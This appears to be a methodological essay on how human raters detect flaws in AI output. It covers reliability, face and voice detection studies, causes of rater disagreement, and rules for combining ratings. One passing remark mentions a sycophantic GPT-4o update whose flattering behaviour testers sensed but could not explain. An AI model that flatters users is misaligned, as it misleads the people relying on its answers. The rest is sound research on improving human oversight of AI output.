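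A test can be long enough to rank raters overall but too short to show which types of error each rater detects better. Suppose scores on two types of error each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6. If the two sets of scores are equally spread, the difference between them has a reliability of only (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. At the same reliability for each score, a higher correlation would make the difference even less reliable.

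Even when a difference between raters varies with the AI model and the result is repeated, it may only reflect how hard each model's output is to detect. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* reports that performance fell more steeply with age on ChatGPT-4o portraits than on Imagen 3 portraits in both of its groups of participants, so the result is probably not due to luck. But older people could be slightly less sensitive to every portrait and still lose more accuracy on the harder ones, because scores on the easy ones are closer to the maximum. A crossover is more convincing evidence that raters notice different things. For example, Russell's Annotators 2 and 3 each beat the other on a different model's articles.

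### The case for a general ability

If detection were mostly one ability, a single short test would find the best raters for every type of flaw, and separate tests would be unnecessary. The main studies of this question used AI-generated faces and voices, so they tested whether people could recognise AI output rather than find errors in it.

*Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) introduces the AI Face Test, which compares how well people recognise generated faces. Each item shows a real face next to one from StyleGAN, an older image generator, for 1.5 seconds. The participant then clicks where the real face was and gets no feedback. This format largely removes response bias, since nobody can call both faces real. In one study, 250 US adults took a 75-item version, and in another study, 250 took a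 60-item version.

People's scores were fairly stable. A hundred people took the test again a week later, and their two scores correlated at 0.70. The test's reliability, estimated from how consistently people answered different items, was 0.80, so correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.88 (0.70 / √(0.80 × 0.80)). However, both sittings used the same 75 pairs, so some of the stability could come from people reacting to particular faces in the same way twice.

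The researchers also divided the test into four parts and estimated how closely each reflected a common ability. These estimates, called loadings, ranged from 0.57 to 0.72 in the first study and from 0.67 to 0.70 in the second. A loading of 0.7 means the common ability accounts for about half the variation in people's scores on that part. People who did well on one part therefore tended to do well on the others.

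Detection may still involve several abilities. When Chow and colleagues designed the test, they kept only pairs on which performance correlated with performance on the rest of the test. This makes a test more reliable, but it discards any pair that a few people solve through an unusual skill. A developer who wants to find such people should keep those pairs.

Chow and colleagues then tested whether object recognition, the ability to make fine visual distinctions between similar things, predicts a high score. They measured it with two tasks that used unfamiliar, invented objects. In one, people studied six objects for 20 seconds and later had to pick them out from among others. In the other, they saw an object briefly and had to find it among three.

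Object recognition correlated with the AI Face Test at 0.22 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so it explained only 4% to 5% of the variance. It explained more under structural equation modelling, which estimates what several tests have in common and so reduces the effect of measurement error. The figure was then 23% or 14% in the first study, depending on the model, and 18.5% in the second, or 15.7% with a simpler version of the model. General intelligence and experience with AI predicted almost nothing.

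The attenuation formula gives lower figures. The two object-recognition tasks correlated at 0.29 in the first study, so their average has a reliability of about 0.45 as a measure of what they share. The corrected correlation is 0.22 / √(0.45 × 0.80), or 0.37, which corresponds to 14% of the variance. The same calculation for the second study gives about 9%. Object recognition seems to help, but the higher percentages depend on the model.

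The results also depend on whether inattentive participants are excluded. The main analysis leaves out everyone who failed an attention check, such as one with a cartoon face in place of a photograph. The *Supplemental information* repeats the analysis with the first 250 people to take part, whether or not they passed every check. In the first study, this added back 32 people, 22 of whom had failed only one of 12 checks. The explained variance fell from 23.4% to 8.8%. The weight of object recognition in the model fell from 0.49 to 0.17, while that of face recognition rose from about zero to 0.16. The claim that object recognition matters and face recognition doesn't therefore depends on leaving out about an eighth of the sample. In the second study, which didn't test face recognition, adding back 35 such people made little difference, lowering the explained variance from 15.7% to 13.6%.

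Chow and colleagues attribute the advantage of people with strong object recognition to robust visual processing in difficult conditions, "rather than superior artifact detection". But they chose items in a way that removed most faces with obvious artifacts, so the test was poorly suited to measuring artifact detection.

To see which cues mattered, the researchers had ChatGPT-4o rate nine features of each face, such as skin, hair and reflections. They then compared the 51 people who were best at object recognition with the 51 who were worst. The groups didn't differ significantly on any single cue, and the researchers calculated that for several cues, detecting a difference of the size they saw would take over 1,000 trials. The weaker group depended more on the cues taken together, doing well on pairs with an obvious sign and badly on the others. This evidence is tentative because a model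 supplied the ratings, but it suggests that some good detectors succeed by not depending on any one cue, so they might have flat profiles.

The short viewing time could also have favoured some people over others. When Chow and colleagues gave 51 other people unlimited time, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 73%, and the same pairs were hard. The researchers conclude that the test still measured the same ability. But different people took the two versions, so we can't tell whether the people who do best at a glance would also do best with more time.

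*Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) extends the work to newer faces, generated by ChatGPT-4o. In two studies, 68 and 101 people judged these faces and poor-quality webcam photographs of real people. Most could see a difference between the two, but most took the AI faces for the real ones. Object recognition ability predicted who got the labels the right way round, even after allowing for age, gender and intelligence.

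A rater with a d' of −1.5 separates the two kinds of face as well as one with a d' of +1.5, but uses the labels the wrong way round. A manager might dismiss this rater as the worst in the pool, though a few labelled examples might be enough to correct the error. A rater with a d' of 0 would first have to learn to see the difference between the faces.

### Super-recognisers

Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, make up 1% to 2% of the population, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, compared 36 of them with 89 motivated people whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. The researchers screened out images with obvious flaws, then had everyone judge 200 faces, half of them AI-generated. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of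 the time and the comparison group 50.7%. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, also found an advantage for super-recognisers.

Dunn and colleagues put the gap at 0.55 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen super-recogniser will beat a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 65% of the time. That advantage is too small to justify hiring people on a face-memory test alone. In *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026), Dunn says that some of the best detectors were not super-recognisers.

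The members of the comparison group probably weren't all guessing, even though their average looks like guessing. If the 0.55 refers to the percentage of correct answers, a gap of 6.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 12 points, while guessing on 200 faces would produce only 3.5 points. In that case, some people must have scored well above 50% and others well below it. The low scorers may have seen a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, as Gauthier's participants did.

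The two groups also used different cues. AI-generated faces tend to be unusually average, meaning symmetrical and free of distinctive features. Super-recognisers were more likely to label a face AI if it was very average, while the comparison group didn't use this cue and often assumed that older-looking faces were real. Dunn and colleagues inferred this use of averageness from people's verdicts and computer measurements of the faces, so the evidence doesn't depend on raters explaining their verdicts.

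Chow and colleagues would explain the result differently. They suggest that face-recognition tests may predict AI detection only because they also measure object recognition. The question is still open, because their estimates changed considerably depending on whether 32 careless participants were included. The answer matters less for choosing raters than it might seem, since both studies used faces with few obvious artifacts and so don't show who would notice an extra finger, let alone a wrong dose.

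### The case for separate abilities

Ivory and colleagues tested whether people who are good at recognising AI-generated faces are also good at recognising AI-generated voices. They had 172 people aged 18 to 30 judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of each real. The synthetic faces came from Adobe Firefly and the voices from ElevenLabs' cloning tool. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once. They judged 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices correctly.

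Performance on one task explained only 2% of the variance in performance on the other, and the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = .053). Ivory and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the two abilities are separate, but they warn against reading too much into a null result. They add that a relationship this weak would have little practical importance even if a larger sample made it significant.

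That last argument works only if both tests measured people well, and 20 items of each kind is few. Ivory and colleagues don't report the tests' reliabilities, so the rough estimate below is a new calculation from their figures.

The face scores had a mean d' of 0.85 and a variance of 0.41 (standard deviation 0.64). With 20 real and 20 synthetic faces, luck should account for about 0.17 of that variance, so the scores' reliability, the share of variance not due to luck, is roughly 0.6. The voice scores had a mean d' of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 (standard deviation 0.45). Luck should account for about 0.16 of that, so their reliability is roughly 0.2. Reliabilities calculated from the spread in the percentages of correct answers are almost the same.

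The share of people in the study who did no better than chance also shows real differences between people in recognising faces, but hardly any in recognising voices. If everyone had been equally good at recognising voices, about 37% would have scored at or below chance by luck, and 35.5% did. If everyone had been equally good at recognising faces, only about 3% would have scored that low, but 12.8% did.

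An explained variance of 2% corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.15. Dividing this by √(0.6 × 0.2), which is about 0.35, gives a true correlation of roughly 0.4. Even if recognising faces and voices were the same ability, tests this noisy would produce a correlation of only about 0.35, which would explain 12% of the variance.

This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0 to 0.29, which corresponds to a true correlation anywhere from 0 to about 0.8. The voice reliability is also uncertain, because it is a small difference between two similar numbers. If it were 0.1, the estimated true correlation would be about 0.6, and if it were 0.3, about 0.35. The results count somewhat against a single ability that covers both media, but they are consistent with either substantial overlap or no overlap. Researchers would need to test each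 person on a little over 100 faces and roughly 600 voices to bring both tests to a reliability of 0.8, assuming similar people and items.

If the true correlation is around 0.4, raters who are one standard deviation above average on faces will, on average, be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on voices. A developer would gain something by favouring people who do well on any good test, but would still have to test them on the medium they will work in. The estimates from Chow and colleagues support much the same policy, since object recognition explains at most a quarter of the reliable differences on their test.

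### Whether raters know how good they are

Chow and colleagues asked people how good they were at spotting AI before giving them the AI Face Test, and the answers correlated with the scores at only 0.08. A single question is a crude measure, but the result gives no reason to prefer volunteers who call themselves good at spotting AI, even though asking people is much easier than testing them. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) instead asked for confidence on each face and found, as mentioned earlier, that the most error-prone people were the most confident.

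Ivory and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after every answer. People who were confident about faces tended to be confident about voices too, and the two sets of ratings shared 66% of their variance. Confidence was far more consistent across faces and voices than detection skill was, and that consistency makes it easy to mistake for skill.

Confidence can still be useful if a rater is more confident when right than when wrong. To measure this, researchers pair correct and incorrect answers from the same person and calculate how often the correct one had the higher confidence rating, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For faces the average was 0.59, so confidence was a weak but real guide. For voices it was 0.48, which Ivory and colleagues interpret as worse than no insight.

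Average confidence on voices was slightly higher for correct answers (3.83) than for incorrect ones (3.74), so the two measures point in opposite directions. At best, confidence was almost no guide to whether a judgement of a voice was right, and an employer who gave confident raters more weight could have made the results worse. This may be because the task was difficult, not because of anything special about voices, since people who are mostly guessing have few well-founded answers to be confident about.

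Dunn and colleagues' findings fit that explanation. Super-recognisers, who did somewhat better than chance, were more often right when they felt sure. The comparison group, which was at chance on average, showed no link between confidence and accuracy.

Asking raters about a related everyday skill may be more informative than asking them about AI. *Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory* reports that Taiwanese participants who reported less trouble recognising people in daily life were more accurate at identifying real faces. But they could have scored higher on real faces just by answering "real" more often, so this isn't clear evidence that they were better at telling real faces from fake ones.

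A developer can collect confidence ratings on seeded items with almost no extra effort and check, for each rater and type of flaw, whether the rater is right more often when more confident. If a rater's confidence tracks accuracy on wrong numbers but not on omitted warnings, the developer can give extra weight to that rater's confident judgments about numbers and ignore the confidence ratings on warnings.

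## Finding out why raters disagree

Seeded items show what a rater can catch, but most of the output raters judge has no known answer. When two raters pass a medical summary and a third flags it, the developer needs to know why they disagree before choosing a verdict.

### Four causes of a split

The third rater may have seen an error that the other two missed. Or all three may have seen the same thing but applied different standards, often because the instructions were vague about what counts as a flaw. The summary may be ambiguous, for example if the patient's notes contradict each other. Or a rater may have carelessly skipped a line or clicked the wrong button.

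| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One rater saw a real flaw | The others find it too once they know where to look | Record the flaw and who caught it |
| Different standards | Everyone agrees on what is there, but not on whether it counts | Choose a standard and write it into the instructions |
| Ambiguous item | Two readings fit the same text | Supply the missing information, or record both answers |
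| Carelessness | The rater doesn't repeat the verdict | Correct the label, and look at workload and feedback |

Misdiagnosing why raters disagree can be expensive. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on rating quality and interviewed ten researchers who had done or managed rating work. The paper describes managers who treated all low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. Disagreement on that scale more likely comes from unclear instructions or items that can't be settled, and in either case new raters will disagree too.

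Published lists of why raters disagree tend to leave out the case where one rater notices a flaw that other careful raters missed. Harvey and colleagues list error, unclear instructions, items with too little information, subjectivity, and raters from the wrong population. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) divide disagreement about AI safety into mistakes in carrying out the task, unclear policy and differing values. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) proposes that an adjudicator, who reviews contested items, sort disagreements into coding errors, missing context, defective items and conflicts between criteria. None of these lists has a separate category for the flaw only one rater noticed, so a manager using them could easily record that rater's correct judgment as an error or a difference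 of opinion.

### What kappa can't tell you

Many teams sum up disagreement in a single statistic. Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree if each flagged the same number of items at random:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

In Cohen's kappa, Pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more raters. Its Pₒ is the average share of rater pairs who agree on an item, and its Pₑ is calculated from how often the raters flag items overall.

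Suppose two raters check 100 summaries and each flags 20, including ten that both flag. They agree on 80 summaries. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.38. Kappa is the same whether the unshared flags are correct or mistaken. If every flag is correct, each rater caught ten errors that the other missed, and together they found 30. If only the shared flags are correct, they found ten errors and raised 20 false alarms.

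Kappa is even harder to interpret when flaws are rare. If two raters each flag just one of the 100 summaries, and they choose different ones, they agree on 98% of the summaries but kappa is slightly below zero.

Two raters can have a high kappa and still miss the same errors. If 20 summaries contain errors and both raters flag only the same ten, kappa is 1, but both have missed the other ten.

Something similar happened in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), where three retina specialists independently graded nearly 2,000 photographs for diabetic eye disease. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The majority grade from the first round matched the final grade with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.91. But the first-round majority had missed 11.9%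 of the cases that the specialists finally graded as moderate or worse. Because they discussed only the images they disagreed on, they would not have caught a sign of disease that all three had overlooked.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer can distinguish the causes of disagreement by having raters rate a sample again, showing them each other's evidence, and comparing their average ratings. They have to rate the sample again before seeing each other's evidence, because afterwards their second ratings would no longer be independent.

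To **re-rate a sample**, each rater judges some of the same items again a few weeks later, mixed with new work and without seeing the earlier answers. The sample should include items on which everyone agreed, to show how often the rater changes verdicts in general. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check. There is no accepted rule for how long to wait between ratings.

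A changed verdict doesn't show which answer was wrong. Someone who catches a subtle error half the time will also contradict themselves, so the developer should check a withdrawn flag before deleting it. A repeated verdict can also be mistaken. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They trained a simple model on each person's labels and compared each model's rules with those learned from expert labels. Some people had apparently judged the whole conversation, including the user's harmful messages, when they were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. They would probably do the same on a second viewing, and they need clearer instructions.

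When a rater in the minority flags an error that the others passed, that rater marks the exact place and explains in a sentence what is wrong. The others look at it and judge again. They may see the error, see the same thing but deny that it matters, or find that the text supports both readings. If the minority rater passed something that the others flagged, the others provide the evidence.

A rater who flags a response but can't point to a problem in it may have made a mistake, but may also have noticed something real. OpenAI's testers, for example, couldn't explain their unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. An unexplained flag from a rater with a good record is worth investigating further.

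*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a test much like this one on a language task. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without names attached. They no longer endorsed 11.4% of their own reasons, and for 17.2% of the reasons, most of the writer's colleagues did not endorse what the writer had said.

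In one pair of sentences, the first said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction, but two others pointed out that the first sentence gives no upper limit. In the second round, the rater who had seen a contradiction rejected their own reason, yet two of their three colleagues accepted it, including one who had pointed out the missing upper limit. A colleague's approval is therefore weak confirmation if the colleague loses nothing by giving it.

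The design also doesn't show whether people withdrew a label because a colleague persuaded them or because they noticed a slip they would have caught anyway, since they saw their own reasons beside everyone else's.

Raters may also give way because they are outnumbered or because a colleague is senior, so it helps to check for pressure. *Cicero* (2018) reports that discussion raised individual workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8% on a word-association task, and argues that a lone dissenter can in principle win the others over by reasoning. But if most workers start with the right answer, following the majority will raise accuracy too. The eye specialists provide better evidence that reasoning changes minds, because their final grades sometimes went against their own initial majority. Pressure from the majority can't explain those cases, though a confident individual might have swayed the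 others.

Several precautions help:

- The developer hides names and vote counts, and raters answer privately.
- Anyone who changes their verdict has to describe the flaw in their own words.
- Some of the evidence is false. The developer writes plausible objections to items known to be sound and counts how many each rater accepts. A rater who accepts most of them, as one of Riley's translators did with planted error marks, confirms very little by agreeing.
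- A random half of the raters learn only that a colleague flagged the item, and the other half also see the evidence. If both groups change their verdicts equally often, the evidence made no difference.

Raters should also be allowed to keep disagreeing. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists independently graded each image to set the reference grade. If they still disagreed after grading it three times, a separate senior specialist chose the grade.

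If raters judge the same items, or a random share of them, a difference in their average scores suggests that one is stricter. But a rater who notices more errors will also flag more, and false-alarm rates on seeded items help distinguish this from strictness. The developer should also compare averages for each type of flaw, because people can be strict about one type and lenient about another.

With enough overlapping ratings, a statistical model can partly explain why raters disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of items from stable differences between raters and from the tendency of particular pairs to agree. In its case study, much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual raters, and ambiguous items were not the main source. The model can't show whether a habit reflects what raters see or what they object to.

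When raters use different standards, discussion should produce a rule. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who disagree about an item explain their criteria to each other and then write a guideline for similar cases. Some of Krause's specialists had been using a wider danger zone than the one in the official protocol when grading a swelling of the retina, and the group resolved the disagreement by returning to the protocol.

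### A worked example

Raters P, Q and R each check the same 100 AI-written medical summaries against the patients' notes. All three flag ten summaries, nobody flags 78, and they split on 12. Nine of the splits have one flag and three have two, bringing the total across all summaries to 45 flags out of 300 verdicts. The observed agreement, Pₒ, is (88 + 12 × ⅓) / 100 = 0.92, and the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.69.

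The developer first mixes the 12 summaries into the raters' later work, along with some that everyone agreed on. P and R repeat all their verdicts. Q reverses three, dropping two flags and adding one for a wrong date that the others had caught. Nobody can find an error in the two summaries Q no longer flags, so all three disagreements look like slips by Q.

Next, the raters exchange evidence on the remaining nine. P alone flagged three summaries and highlights a dose in each that differs from the notes. R alone flagged four and points out that they give no follow-up date. P and Q agree that the date is missing but don't think a summary needs one. P and R both flagged the last two because, in each case, the notes say the patient stopped a drug that the summary lists as current. Q points to another page of the notes, which lists the drug as current.

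To check whether Q and R are just giving in to pressure to agree, the developer includes six false objections to sound summaries. Q rejects all six and R rejects five. Both also write down the correct dose for each of P's three flags, which they couldn't do if they were only being agreeable.

Finally, the developer compares totals, though the sample is too small for these alone to prove anything. P flagged 16 summaries, Q 12 and R 17. P and R look about equally strict, but P's extra flags include the three wrong doses and R's include the four missing dates.

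| Splits | Who disagreed | Diagnosis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | P flagged, Q and R passed | P saw a real flaw | Mark all three as flawed |
| 4 | R flagged, P and Q passed | Different standards | Decide whether a follow-up date is required |
| 2 | P and R flagged, Q passed | Ambiguous notes | Ask the clinic which entry is current |
| 3 | Q against P and R | Carelessness | Correct Q's verdicts |

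A majority vote would have passed all three wrong doses.

### Three psychiatrists and one scale

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied a task close to real oversight. After a 90-minute joint practice session, three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They used eight scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

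The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than Psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons, a lower score in 15% and the same score in 33%.

| Average score | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
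|---|---|---|---|
| All scales | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

The widest gap was on the boundaries scale, which covers how clearly a response explains the AI's limits and recommends professional help. A and C disagreed about the scale itself rather than about particular responses. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 (96%) that A scored 4 and 89% of the rest.

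In interviews, Rater C explained that a response had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional to score high. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect coherent clinical philosophies and doubt that more practice or adjudication would resolve them.

The scale may also have caused some of the disagreement. A score of 2 is for responses that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A response that recommends care but doesn't say it comes from an AI fits neither description. With two yes-or-no questions, the psychiatrists could have recorded both facts and then debated how much a missing disclaimer matters.

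The study's interpretation of its harm scores also seems backwards. C's high averages are presented as evidence that C saw the most potential harm, but a 5 on the study's rubric means no foreseeable harm. So C, the strictest of the three on boundaries and empathy, was the most lenient on harm. If a developer raised all of C's scores to correct for strictness, C's harm scores would move even further from the others'.

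Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from carelessness. They also didn't show each other evidence during the main ratings, so one of them may have noticed dangers that the others missed. This matters most for the responses about suicidal thoughts, where scores were among the furthest apart.

### Hazards that only some clinicians catch

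In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices between pairs of AI answers to medical questions, made by more than 700 clinicians who also scored answers for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. They write that experts' scores for an answer may be far apart because only some experts caught a hidden hazard, because the question was too vague, or because different specialties read the scoring criteria differently.

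They don't count how often each of these happens. They do report that clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, as one would expect if some knew facts that others didn't. But the clinicians came from more than 28 countries, and differences between national guidelines could have the same effect.

Their main result shows how preference data can fail to record a hazard. Among about 5,200 choices with full scores, clinicians preferred an answer they had rated as less harmless in only 4% of cases. In another 42%, they had given both answers the same harmlessness score. Many of those pairs were probably equally safe, so the 42% isn't an error rate, but it means that a preference often carries no information about safety. If one clinician rejects an answer because of a dangerous dose and another prefers it because it is clearly written, the two votes cancel out. A separate box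 for reporting anything dangerous would preserve the first clinician's reason so that the others could check it.

### Is disagreement worth keeping?

In 2013, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty introduced CrowdTruth, a framework that challenged the habit of merging ratings into one answer. They argued that disagreement often reveals real ambiguity, which a merged label conceals. According to *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), they traced disagreement to the task, the input and the rater. For example, raters could label "Berlin" as a place or a government in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", so the instructions have to say which label to use.

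In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 people judge each of nearly 500 sentence pairs, and found that some disagreements persist even with more ratings or more context. Davani and colleagues argued in 2022 that majority votes can erase systematic differences between raters on subjective questions. Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, also from 2022, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labels, as distinct from slips of attention.

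This tradition mostly defends disagreement over questions with several reasonable answers. Whether a dose is wrong has only one right answer, and if a single rater notices the error, the majority is mistaken. The argument for listening to that rater doesn't depend on whether a question can have more than one right answer.

Critics reply that much disagreement comes only from unclear instructions and inattention. The sentence-pair study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues gives them some support. Agreement, measured by a statistic related to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped labels that raters had given but no longer endorsed, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that the raters' colleagues endorsed. Krause's specialists also resolved many of their disagreements by defining the grades more precisely.

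Those are good reasons to fix instructions and slips first, but some disagreement remains afterwards. The sentence pairs had an average of 1.76 different labels at the start, 1.50 after raters had checked their own labels, and 1.28 after colleagues had checked them. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier raters disagreed, so ordinary work may contain less real ambiguity. On the other hand, discarding labels that colleagues reject will raise agreement whether or not the colleagues are right.

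A more practical objection is that training needs a single target. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed their items were ambiguous but still needed one label for each. A developer can accept this without letting the majority choose the label. If the evidence shows that the dose is wrong, the label should be "flawed". If the raters are applying different standards, the developer has to choose one, since averaging Psychiatrist A's 4 and Psychiatrist C's 2 gives a 3 that neither would defend. Keeping the individual ratings and reasons costs little and lets the developer change the standard later without paying for all the ratings again.

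Investigating every disagreement would be too expensive for most projects, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often each cause occurs. If the developer ran these tests on 30 of P's lone flags about doses and found that 27 identified real errors, it would have good reason to act on P's next one even when two other raters disagree.

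## Combining ratings when only one person sees the flaw

A developer who acts on P's lone flags about doses is no longer using a majority vote for that kind of error. Whether to do the same for other raters and flaws depends on how many more real flaws this would catch and how many false alarms it would add. The developer can estimate both from the raters' detection profiles.

### Two raters and 1,000 pictures

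Raters A and B, from the opening example, check generated pictures. A catches 90% of anatomy flaws and 30% of lighting flaws, B does the reverse, and each wrongly flags 10% of flawless pictures. Suppose both check the same 1,000 pictures, of which 25 have an anatomy flaw, 25 have a lighting flaw and 950 are flawless. Each rater alone would catch 30 flaws and raise 95 false alarms.

How well raters A and B do together depends on how their errors overlap. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent within each type of picture. This would mean, for example, that among pictures with anatomy flaws, B is as likely to catch a flaw that A missed as one that A caught.

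Under the any-flag rule, a flaw goes undetected only if both raters miss it. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for either type, so the rule catches 93% of the 50 flaws, or 46.5. A sound picture passes only if both raters pass it. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the rule also flags 19% of the 950 sound pictures, or 180.5.

The developer could instead count a picture as flawed only if both raters flag it, which for two raters is the same as a majority vote. Both catch a given flaw with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the pair catches 13.5 flaws. Both flag a given sound picture with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which gives 9.5 false alarms. The pair catches fewer than half as many flaws as either rater would alone.

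The two rules differ only on the 204 pictures with a single flag, of which 33 are flawed and 171 are sound. Suppose an adjudicator looks at only these, sees what the first rater marked, accepts 90% of the real flaws and rejects 90% of the false alarms. The total is then 13.5 + 0.9 × 33 = 43.2 flaws caught and 9.5 + 0.1 × 171 = 26.6 false alarms. This adds 204 looks to the original 2,000 ratings.

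Most of that gain depends on the adjudicator seeing the evidence. If a third rater judged the 204 pictures without the evidence and caught 60% of the flaws, as A and B do on average, the total would be only 33.3.

If the raters name the type of flaw, the developer can also accept only A's anatomy flags and B's lighting flags. This specialist rule catches 45 flaws, nearly as many as the any-flag rule. If each rater's false alarms are split equally between the two types, it also produces about half as many false alarms.

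| Rule | Flaws caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 30 | 95 |
| Any flag | 46.5 | 180.5 |
| Both must agree | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| Third rater votes on single flags | 33.3 | 26.6 |
| Adjudicator sees the evidence for single flags | 43.2 | 26.6 |
| Each rater's flags count only for their stronger type | 45 | 92.6 |

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a form of tie-breaking in which an AI model gives one of the first two verdicts. A second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree. On six data sets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. Because the researchers reanalysed old verdicts, their tie-breaker resembles the third rater in the table, and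 the study doesn't show how much an adjudicator gains from seeing the evidence.

### Five experts and ten crowdworkers

The any-flag rule does badly when every rater is good. The five text experts in the study by Russell and colleagues each wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12.0% of the 150 human-written articles. If their errors were independent, the probability that none of them would flag a given human-written article would be 0.933 × 0.880 × 0.980 × 0.940 × 0.987 = 0.75, so the any-flag rule would wrongly flag about 25% of these articles.

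The published counts give a rough check on that estimate. The experts raised 42 false alarms, never more than two on the same article. Counted round by round, these must have fallen on between 25 and 42 articles, or 17% to 28%. The majority vote produced no false alarms and missed only the article about the telescope, so the any-flag rule would have caught only one more.

Crowdworkers judging videos had the opposite problem. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) used 48 videos from each of two collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge. In each set, 12 videos were authentic and 36 had altered sound, pictures or both. Ten people judged each video, which counted as manipulated if at least six said it was. Like the text study, this tests whether people can recognise synthetic material, not whether they can find errors.

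The majority caught only ten of the 36 manipulated videos from AV-Deepfake1M and 20 of the 36 from the Trusted Media Challenge, with one false alarm in each set. But 35 of the manipulated videos in the first set and all 36 in the second received a flag from at least one worker. Soprano and colleagues don't report how many authentic videos received at least one flag, but individual workers flagged authentic videos 22.5% of the time. If ten workers err independently at that rate, at least one will flag a given authentic video 92% of the time, so treating a video as manipulated whenever anyone flags it would be nearly useless.

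A majority vote can't help when the typical rater is more likely to miss a flaw than to catch it, and adding voters makes the group even more likely to miss it. If each rater has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, a majority of three catches it 22% of the time, a majority of five 16% and a majority of 11 only 8%. Workers flagged the manipulated videos in AV-Deepfake1M 45% of the time.

The developer can also set a threshold between one flag and six. Workers flagged manipulated AV-Deepfake1M videos twice as often as authentic ones, so four flags out of ten are some evidence of manipulation. If votes were independent and all videos equally difficult, a threshold of four would catch about 74% of the manipulated videos and wrongly flag about 17% of the authentic ones. The developer can find the best threshold on seeded items and then apply it to new work.

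Soprano and colleagues also tried giving more weight to workers who had done well on their other videos. This raised the share of manipulated videos caught from 28% to 36% in the first set and from 56% to 67% in the second, but false alarms also rose, from one to three in the first set and from one to two in the second. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant. Each worker had judged only four videos, so each weight was based on three other answers, far too few to measure a worker's reliability.

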